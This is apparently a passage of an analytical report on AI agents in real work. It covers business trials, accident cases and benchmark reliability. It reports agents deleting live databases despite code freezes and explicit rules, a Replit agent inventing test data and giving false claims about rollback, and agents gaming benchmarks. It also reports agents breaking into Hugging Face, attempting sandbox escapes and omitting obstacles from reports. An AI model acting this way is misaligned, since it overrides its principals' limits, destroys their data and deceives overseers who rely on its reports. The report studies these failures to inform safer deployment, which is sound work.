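In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept its AI assistant, and said in November 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million.

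The two announcements could both be true if the assistant handles simple requests well and people are needed for the rest. Siemiatkowski's admission is more credible than the savings estimates, since he had little to gain from it. But Klarna has an interest in both, and neither includes the number of customers who got a wrong answer. Alibaba's randomised trial gives better evidence about the effect of a service agent.

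### Research with and without a laboratory

In drug research, laboratory tests can show whether a model's design works, however convincing the model's explanation is. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes using its general-purpose models to design proteins that bind to chosen target molecules. Researchers usually use specialised biology models to find such proteins, which is an early step towards some drugs and diagnostic tests.

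GPT-6.2 produced the designs through reasoning and code. Specialised models then helped supply the amino acid sequences and choose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

A success rate of 11% can be useful in protein design, unlike in customer service, because a laboratory can test many proteins and keep the few that work. Specialised models have done better on other targets. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) reported a success rate of 19% across five targets. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because some targets are much easier than others and laboratories set different thresholds for binding. OpenAI's result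 also came from GPT-6.2 and the specialised models it used. Testing the same number of designs made without those models would show how much GPT-6.2 contributed. A protein that binds its target may still be unsafe, unstable or ineffective in the body.

Mollick also tested Fable 5.2 on research that no laboratory could check. He asked it to find an open question in entrepreneurship, preregister a study (record its hypothesis and methods before seeing results), and write the paper. Fable studied company registration fees and estimated that new registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records showed no comparable change in business activity, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little.

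Mollick thinks the paper is close to a real contribution, and it took less than an hour of his time. But Fable never actually preregistered the study. It kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results, which defeats the purpose of preregistration. The paper also grew to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. Mollick had GPT-6 Pro review the paper, and it twice found problems that needed fixing. No person has fully checked the results, so the paper is much weaker evidence of research ability than a protein that binds in a laboratory.

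### How the cases compare

| Case | What the agent could do | Length | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Choose stock and prices | About a month | Lost money | Anthropic's report |
| Project Vend, second phase | The same, but a person approved purchases | Several months | Few loss-making weeks | Anthropic's report |
| Andon Market | Hire, buy and set prices, with large purchases approved | First four months | $62,000 down | Reporters, staff and customers |
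| Stockholm café | Hire staff and order supplies | First months, on Gemini | $38,000 spent, $9,000 earned | Press reports and Andon Labs |
| AI Village charity goal | Use its own computer, with advice from visitors | 30 days | About $2,000 raised | Public record of the agents' work |
| Klarna | Answer routine enquiries | Since 2024 | Work of 853 staff, by Klarna's estimate | Company figures |
| Protein designs | Design proteins, with specialised models | One round of tests | About 11% bound | Laboratory tests reported by OpenAI |
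| Prebid Brief | Research and plan a business | Stopped before launch | Demonstration, no customers | One expert user |

Andon Market has the most independent evidence and one of the worst results, while Klarna's large savings are self-reported. That doesn't mean Klarna exaggerated, because the two agents did different work. Klarna's assistant answers one enquiry at a time and can pass a hard one to a person, whereas Luna had to remember its own rules, orders and work schedules for months. Luna's mistakes were also easier for outsiders to see, because they could walk into the shop, while a Klarna customer sees only their own chat.

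## Accidents when agents acted without review

The agent in Project Vend lost money on metal cubes, but people stopped some of its worse ideas, such as an illegal onion contract, before they took effect. When an agent runs unsupervised, no one is there to stop such ideas.

Benchmarks seldom measure the damage done by agents' unsupervised mistakes, so accident reports are the main public evidence of it. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these reports, because they leave out the runs that went well and favour severe or amusing cases. Less visible errors, like those that gradually damaged documents over repeated edits, may never be reported.

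### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds, tests and publishes an app from a plain-language description. By the seventh day he had run up more than $600 in extra charges and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false test reports.

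Lemkin then discovered that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had told the agent not to proceed without his approval. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still reach the live data because Replit did not yet automatically separate live databases from development databases. When Lemkin tried to impose another freeze two days later, the agent broke it within seconds.

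When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its database queries returned no results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation even if it is wrong.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, could not restore the data. The Stack noted that rollbacks include database changes, according to Replit's own quick-start guide. Lemkin eventually found that the rollback worked.

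Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollbacks and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not make changes. Separating the databases protects live data even when an agent ignores its instructions.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using a Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system for testing changes.

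The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access token that was intended for a narrow purpose but gave broad control over PocketOS's systems, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, but it also removed the live database. Railway didn't ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

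After the agent deleted PocketOS's database, some rental companies could not find bookings for people who arrived to collect cars. The newest working backup was three months old. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that Crane spent hours with customers reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some reports treated part of the data as permanently lost, but Geo News reports in *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* that PocketOS recovered it two days later.

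The agent had a rule against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane still blamed Railway's design more than the model. He had contacted lawyers by then, which gave him a reason to stress Railway's faults, but a person who sent the same command by mistake would have lost the same data.

### Amazon's disputed outage

Amazon disputes press accounts of an accident in its cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had made the changes without a second person's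 approval, which is normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the problem affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It rejects the employees' claim that a second AI-related incident disrupted AWS.

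The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the employees also described permissions that were too broad. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and the permissions would have allowed that. But Kiro selected deletion as the solution, whereas an ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that command into it. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the permissions, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't determine how much each cause contributed.

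### A buyer at the door

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent, Muse, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. He was asking 15 Canadian dollars. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup for that evening.

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives a timeline from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account read "Yep I'm here!" The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb didn't know about the visit until Muse sent him an update about the failed sale.

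Robb first said Muse had shared his address without permission. After a Meta executive got involved, he explained he had given permission without realising it, according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. Muse had written a template for the listing that included the pickup address, and Robb had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". He expected Muse to check with him before sending the address to anyone, but it went to everyone who made an offer.

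Muse was therefore acting within its permissions when it gave out the address, though the message that Robb was home was false. In a separate mistake that its permissions don't explain, Muse suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for another item. Meta acknowledged this error to the Associated Press, whose report the Los Angeles Times published as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Robb and the buyer made amends, and he disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but the disclosure of the address could not be undone.

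### Separating the agent's error from the owner's

In each of these accidents, the agent had more access than its task needed. An agent fixing a staging system doesn't need to delete live storage, and one selling a keyboard can answer questions about it without sending every bidder the seller's address. Either narrower access or better decisions alone would have prevented most of the damage.

Sometimes the operator makes most of the mistakes. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to move one of his websites onto the same cloud setup as another, DataTalks.Club. Claude advised keeping them separate, but he didn't think a second setup was worth the cost. He managed the servers with Terraform, a program that builds or destroys whole systems from a written description, and forgot to supply the file recording what already existed, so the agent created duplicates.

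Grigorev stopped it and uploaded the file, expecting the agent to finish removing the duplicates first. Instead, the agent ran a "destroy" command on everything the file listed, including the DataTalks.Club website, a database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. Grigorev said he had relied too much on the agent, and he now runs destructive commands himself. The agent had followed the file correctly, but a careful engineer would probably have asked before destroying a working website.

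Instructions were a poor safeguard at both SaaStr and PocketOS. A model receives a rule as part of the same text as everything else and usually follows it, but nothing stops the model from breaking the rule unless the surrounding software enforces it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents under evaluation at OpenAI went much further in July 2026, breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days.

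An agent's mistaken reports make accidents worse because the owner often depends on the agent to learn what happened. Agents on AutomationBench frequently reported success after failing, and the Replit agent's false test reports also hid faults. Agents can also report their failures accurately. Muse told Robb about the missed pickup and the false reply, though only after the buyer had gone.

SaaStr, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club all got their data back, but at first none of their owners could be sure they would. A tested backup stored where the agent couldn't reach it would have made all three deletions much less serious. Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In July 2026 the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups had saved only part of the data. One case can't show whether such errors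 are becoming rarer.

### Counting accidents

Lemkin, Crane and Robb posted about their accidents on social media, and Amazon employees talked to a newspaper. Companies that don't disclose their accidents are missing from the record, and those with the largest losses may have the strongest legal and commercial reasons not to disclose them.

Reports can also blame AI before the cause is clear. In autumn 2026 the finished edit of a season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* disappeared from a server weeks before its planned premiere. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the files. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and a failed backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TV4's explanation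 doesn't rule out an agent, since giving one too much access could also be a human error. The raw footage survived, but Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

In March 2026, Amazon rejected reports that AI-written code had caused several outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal page.

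Larger collections have the same gaps. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and the list doesn't include how many agents were running.

Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported a far larger number of incidents from OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers. The count includes any action that independent evaluators would consider problematic, in testing or real use, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Developers run so many tests that a low rate can produce such a total. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, which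 would come to 15,000 attempts in a million runs. But Anthropic designed those tests so the agent could not finish the task any other way, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary work.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Calls that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of the sample.

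A 0.8% rate of irreversible calls can add up over a whole job. The agent that reconciled the law firm's accounts made 41 tool calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, about 28% of jobs that long would contain at least one. They probably cluster, though, since an agent that writes to customers makes many and one that edits code may make none. Most irreversible calls also do no harm, because most emails are fine. The 0.8% therefore measures only how often agents do something they can't undo, and an accident rate would also have to account for how often those actions cause harm.

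Based on Anthropic's figures, anywhere from 0% to 0.8% of all calls could have been irreversible and reviewed by nobody. If people were involved in irreversible calls as often as in others, the share would be about 0.2%, or some 2,200 calls in the sample.

Claude could also misjudge which calls are irreversible, because it classified each one without seeing the whole job. It could have mistaken a deletion like the one at PocketOS for a harmless change to a test system, as the agent there did. Anthropic adds that some calls may have been simulations, and that customers may review actions in ways it can't see. The sample covers one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of it is software engineering.

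The same study found that 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. Many experienced users were evidently still watching, since they interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A user who is watching can stop an agent that spends an hour on the wrong approach, but watching would hardly have helped Crane, who had only nine seconds to intervene.

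According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. To calculate an accident rate from such a log, the companies would also have to publish how much work their agents did over the same period and how much of it took effect before anyone checked it.

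## How far the results carry over to unsupervised deployment

Without an accident rate, a company that wants to let an agent act without supervision has to judge the risk from benchmarks, trials and logs. These sources give very different figures, even for the same model.

### One model, five figures

Four of the five kinds of evidence below include a result for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The fifth, the log figure, covers whatever agents OpenAI's researchers used in October, possibly including newer internal models. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the result on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports the result on maintainers' criteria.

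| Kind of evidence | Tasks | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-scored software | DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | Coding tasks passed |
| Software on maintainers' criteria | FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | Average rubric score, with zero for blocked patches |
| Expert-compared deliverables | Remote Labor Index | 20.8% | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
| Employer's checklist | Epoch AI's own work | 65% | Average share of requirements met |
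| Company logs | OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | Tasks completed without help |

Each row counts something different, so the average of the five figures, about 50%, doesn't describe any job. Epoch's 65% is the second highest figure, but Epoch would not have accepted any of the work as it stood. Its figure would be zero if it counted only acceptable deliverables, as the Remote Labor Index does.

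The tasks also differ in difficulty. The reference solutions in FrontierCode 2.0 change 67% more files than those in version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.3% to 42.8% between the two versions, and SWE-2's fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. The two models scored nearly the same on the older version but were 18.9 percentage points apart on the newer one.

### Why agents can do worse in use than on tests

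Many benchmarks give the agent the information it needs. Xu and colleagues call work more open when the agent has to discover more of its files, rules and facts. In one example from GDPx, the benchmark of high-value fields, the agent has to work out the facts of a fictional $880 million takeover from about 2,000 files, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. When GDPx appeared in November 2026, the best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

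Nine months earlier, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 74% on GDPval, which supplies the context. But GDPx tasks are also harder in other ways, so missing context probably explains only part of the gap. Giving agents the same tasks with only the relevant files would show how much of the gap it explains. On 31 of the 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase, which also scatters the material, no model scored above 50%, according to The Decoder.

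Contamination can raise a score without making the agent more useful. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce a SWE-bench Verified fix from memory, and agents can also find answers during a test. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes such leaks on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web and working with files. The harness kept each answer in the same file as its question, in a folder the agent could open. In many cases, the agent also went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The researchers have since removed the answers from the files and blocked the common online copies.

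Private tasks reduce this risk, and agents can still do well on them. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a test that the data company built from 65 changes its engineers had made to its own code. Claude Opus 5, in Snowflake's harness, solved 62 of them at least once in three tries. But an unsupervised agent gets one try, and single attempts passed 80% of the time on changes written only in Java and 55% of the time on changes that spanned Java and C++.

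Faulty marking can distort scores even more. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a sound benchmark. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the skill being tested, and the marking should accept the result if and only if the agent completed the task. They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven broke the first condition, and seven broke the second.

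In some of tau-bench's airline tasks, the correct response is to refuse a forbidden request, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that only returned empty replies also left the database unchanged, and it passed 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a freelance programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing a single job.

Zhu and colleagues put the errors at up to 100% in relative terms, enough to turn a true success rate of 20% into a score of 40%. They also cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about the format of answers lowered scores by 5.3%. Benchmark developers may have fixed some of these faults since 2025, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found similar ones a year later. Marking can improve, though. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's rate of passing bad solutions is 81% lower than SWE-Bench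 Pro's.

Agents can also raise their scores by gaming the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did this so often that METR could not get a reliable time horizon for it. GPT-6.2 Astra now leads GDPx and several other benchmarks, but thezvi suspects that it aims for what automated judges reward. He also quotes Every, a 30-person company that tries new models on its own work. Every reported that nobody on its team loved the model and that it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish. Some users with very hard mathematical and scientific problems were much happier with it. These are impressions, and they may reflect how pleasant a model is to work with as much as whether it does the job.

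Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model follows rules more carefully during tests, it will cause more accidents in deployment than the tests suggest. The effect on ability scores is harder to predict, since a model could try harder in a test or hold back. OpenAI also found that the newer model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which matters more when nobody checks the work.

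### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

Even an accurate benchmark score may come from tasks that differ from the work an agent would do when deployed. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. The researchers sampled about 10,000 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks, and a language model assigned each one to fields of work and to skills. In a check of 90 tasks, two people and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

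The researchers found the tasks overwhelmingly concentrated in computing and mathematics, mainly programming. That field accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields also consist largely of computer work but have hardly any tasks:

| Field | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

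Benchmarks also focus mostly on finding information and working with computers, and very little on dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues think researchers favour fields where they can easily write clear instructions and check the answers. Such work is also the easiest to train on, so agents are probably better at the jobs that benchmarks cover than at the jobs they leave out.

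Counting tasks exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because one large set of similar problems can outweigh several small, varied ones. The Remote Labor Index contributes only nine tasks to the count and GDPval only 220, although GDPval covers more fields and skills than most of the other benchmarks. The study also leaves out APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, and it predates Agents' Last Exam. The benchmarks of November 2026 are therefore probably less concentrated than the study found, but there is still far less evidence for a law firm than for a software company.

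### Why benchmarks can also understate ability

A weak harness can hide much of what a model can do. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% in one that keeps it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers can't use the second harness. The standard score is therefore fairer for comparing developers, though the higher one is more relevant to a customer whose product keeps the model's reasoning.

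Less dramatic problems are common. Brand and Burnham note that many of the 79 tools in the APEX-Agents harness merely wrap well-known Python tools, which models could probably use better directly. Princeton's harness lacked a piece of software, so the agent failed every GAIA task that involved an Excel file. Low step limits also hold agents back. In July 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a set of coding benchmarks, raised its step limit for newer models from 250 to 500 to give them more room to explore.

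Most benchmarks also don't let the agent ask anyone questions. Digitalic reports that GPT-6 Astra can ask its user about an unclear point and, while it waits, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. A one-shot test doesn't measure this ability, so it understates how useful the agent would be to a user who is available to answer. The omission matters less for unsupervised deployment, where there may be nobody to answer. A better harness or a larger budget, by contrast, would help an agent with or without supervision.

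### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

A company that plans to skip review needs to know how an agent fails as well as how often. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The Princeton team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on 26 tau-bench airline tasks with verified answers. They ran each task five times and measured the following:

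- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost. The score for results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always passes or always fails a task scores 1, and one that passes four times out of five scores 0.36.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.
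- Predictability is how well an agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent stated a probability c that it had succeeded. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule, such as verifying a customer's identity, with how serious the violation is. A language model judged both.

The overall reliability score averages the first three. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

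Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents handled tool failures well, but rewording an instruction could make some of them fail. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

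Reliability lags behind accuracy, but by less than the raw scores suggest, because reliability starts much nearer its maximum of 1. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate has 80.0% and 0.85. The most accurate agent therefore makes about three quarters fewer errors and has about half the shortfall in reliability.

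Most of the difference between these two agents' reliability scores comes from predictability, at 0.43 and 0.81. Their consistency is closer, at 0.72 and 0.77. Higher accuracy raises predictability by itself. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, since only its failures count against it. The most accurate agent would have scored 0.80 by always claiming certainty, almost the same as its actual 0.81. It scored 0.54 on a measure of whether an agent is more confident about its successes than its failures, where guessing gives 0.5, so its owner could hardly use its confidence to decide which jobs to check.

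These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and the models are older than GPT-6 Astra. A more recent result comes from AA-AnalystAgent, which tests whether a model can find and combine figures in real spreadsheets and reports. According to IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5% and 92.5%, and it would be 92.5% only if the model missed each of the other questions just once.

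### When leaving out review pays

Whether an agent is reliable enough depends on what its mistakes cost. Let p be its chance of doing a job correctly, r the cost of reviewing the job, L the loss from a failure that nobody notices, and h the cost of redoing the job after a reviewer finds a failure. Without review, failures cost an average of (1 − p)L per job. With review, the company pays r every time and redoes only the failures, for an average of r + (1 − p)h. Leaving out review is cheaper when

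1 − p < r / (L − h)

Suppose a review costs $20, an unnoticed failure costs $2,000 and redoing the job costs $100. The right-hand side is 20/1,900, or about 1.05%, so the agent has to succeed more than about 98.9% of the time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would cost the company $200 per job without review and $30 with it. The threshold falls quickly when errors are cheap:

| Loss from an unnoticed failure | Success rate needed to skip review |
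|---|---|
| $200 | 80% |
| $500 | 95% |
| $2,000 | 98.9% |
| $20,000 | 99.9% |
| $1 million | 99.998% |

OpenAI's agents, which succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs, would almost qualify for unsupervised use if each failure cost $200. At $2,000 per failure, GPT-6 Astra's score of 74.1% on DeepSWE would be far too low, even if real work were as tidy as the benchmark. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think high-stakes autonomous work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% (*New Paper*). If reviewing and redoing work cost the same as before, that range would correspond to losses of about $20,000 to $2 million per failure.

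A company can also reduce L instead of waiting for a better agent, for example by keeping backups out of the agent's reach or limiting the size of refunds.

The formula assumes that review catches every failure. If reviewers catch only a share d of failures, the condition becomes 1 − p < r / (d(L − h)). With d at 50%, the threshold in the example drops from 98.9% to 97.9% because the $20 review catches half as many failures, even though the agent is no safer. At a 90% success rate, the average cost is $125 per job with this weaker review, compared with $30 with perfect review. Automated review could miss failures too, since the Remote Labor Index's automated judge accepted GPT-5.5's work nearly three times as often as people did.

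The company also has to know p. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1.05% of the time, it would need to see about 285 jobs in a row without a failure. A perfect score on the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index would not be enough, even if the company's work were exactly like those projects. If the rare failures include one that costs far more than $2,000, an average loss estimated from ordinary mistakes will be too low.

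### How soon agents will reach the thresholds

Scores are rising fast enough that agents could soon pass many of these thresholds. On AutomationBench, the best score rose from 9.9% in April 2026 to 53.9% in November, so the failure rate roughly halved in seven months. If the failure rate kept falling at that pace, the best agent would reach 80% in about nine months and 98.9% in a little over three years. On Zapier's simpler tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%, which was already high enough to skip review in the example if a mistake costs $500.

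This projection assumes that each halving is as hard as the one before. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan similarly expect raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as raising it from 90% to 99%. They don't think it makes sense to extend reliability's recent trend in a straight line, which would give 100% in three years. They also accept that they could be wrong and that very high accuracy might make the other measures unimportant.

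Bolder forecasts have not held up as well. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that Yiyou Sun, who led the work on Agents' Last Exam, said his team built it to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. In July 2026, agents completed about one in four of its tasks.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. They want institutions to find ways to shorten such delays. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to verify and open-ended work. When they had agents write research papers, expert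 reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

An older medical system shows why organisations may be right to move slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own validation but much worse in hospitals.

Adoption figures don't settle the dispute. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, an opinion column from August 2026, cites a global survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. Workers might avoid agents because the agents make too many mistakes or because employers haven't reorganised the work around them. In May, fasterplease argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that even a record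 on METR's chart would not by itself persuade companies to hand over work.

The spread of coding agents supports both sides. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers adopted them widely despite their imperfect reliability because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. Software companies already reviewed code this way, so they had little to reorganise and better models could help immediately. A company that sends refunds or changes customer records automatically may have to build its checks first. Replit added one important safeguard only after its agent had deleted a customer's data.

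Ability therefore probably determines how soon agents work unsupervised where mistakes do little harm and one person can decide to stop checking, as Epoch did when it partly automated its basic charts. Where a mistake costs $20,000, the company in the example would need about 3,000 jobs in a row without a failure before it could be confident of the 99.9% success rate it requires. Faster models don't make those jobs arrive any sooner, and the company would have to restart the count with each new model.
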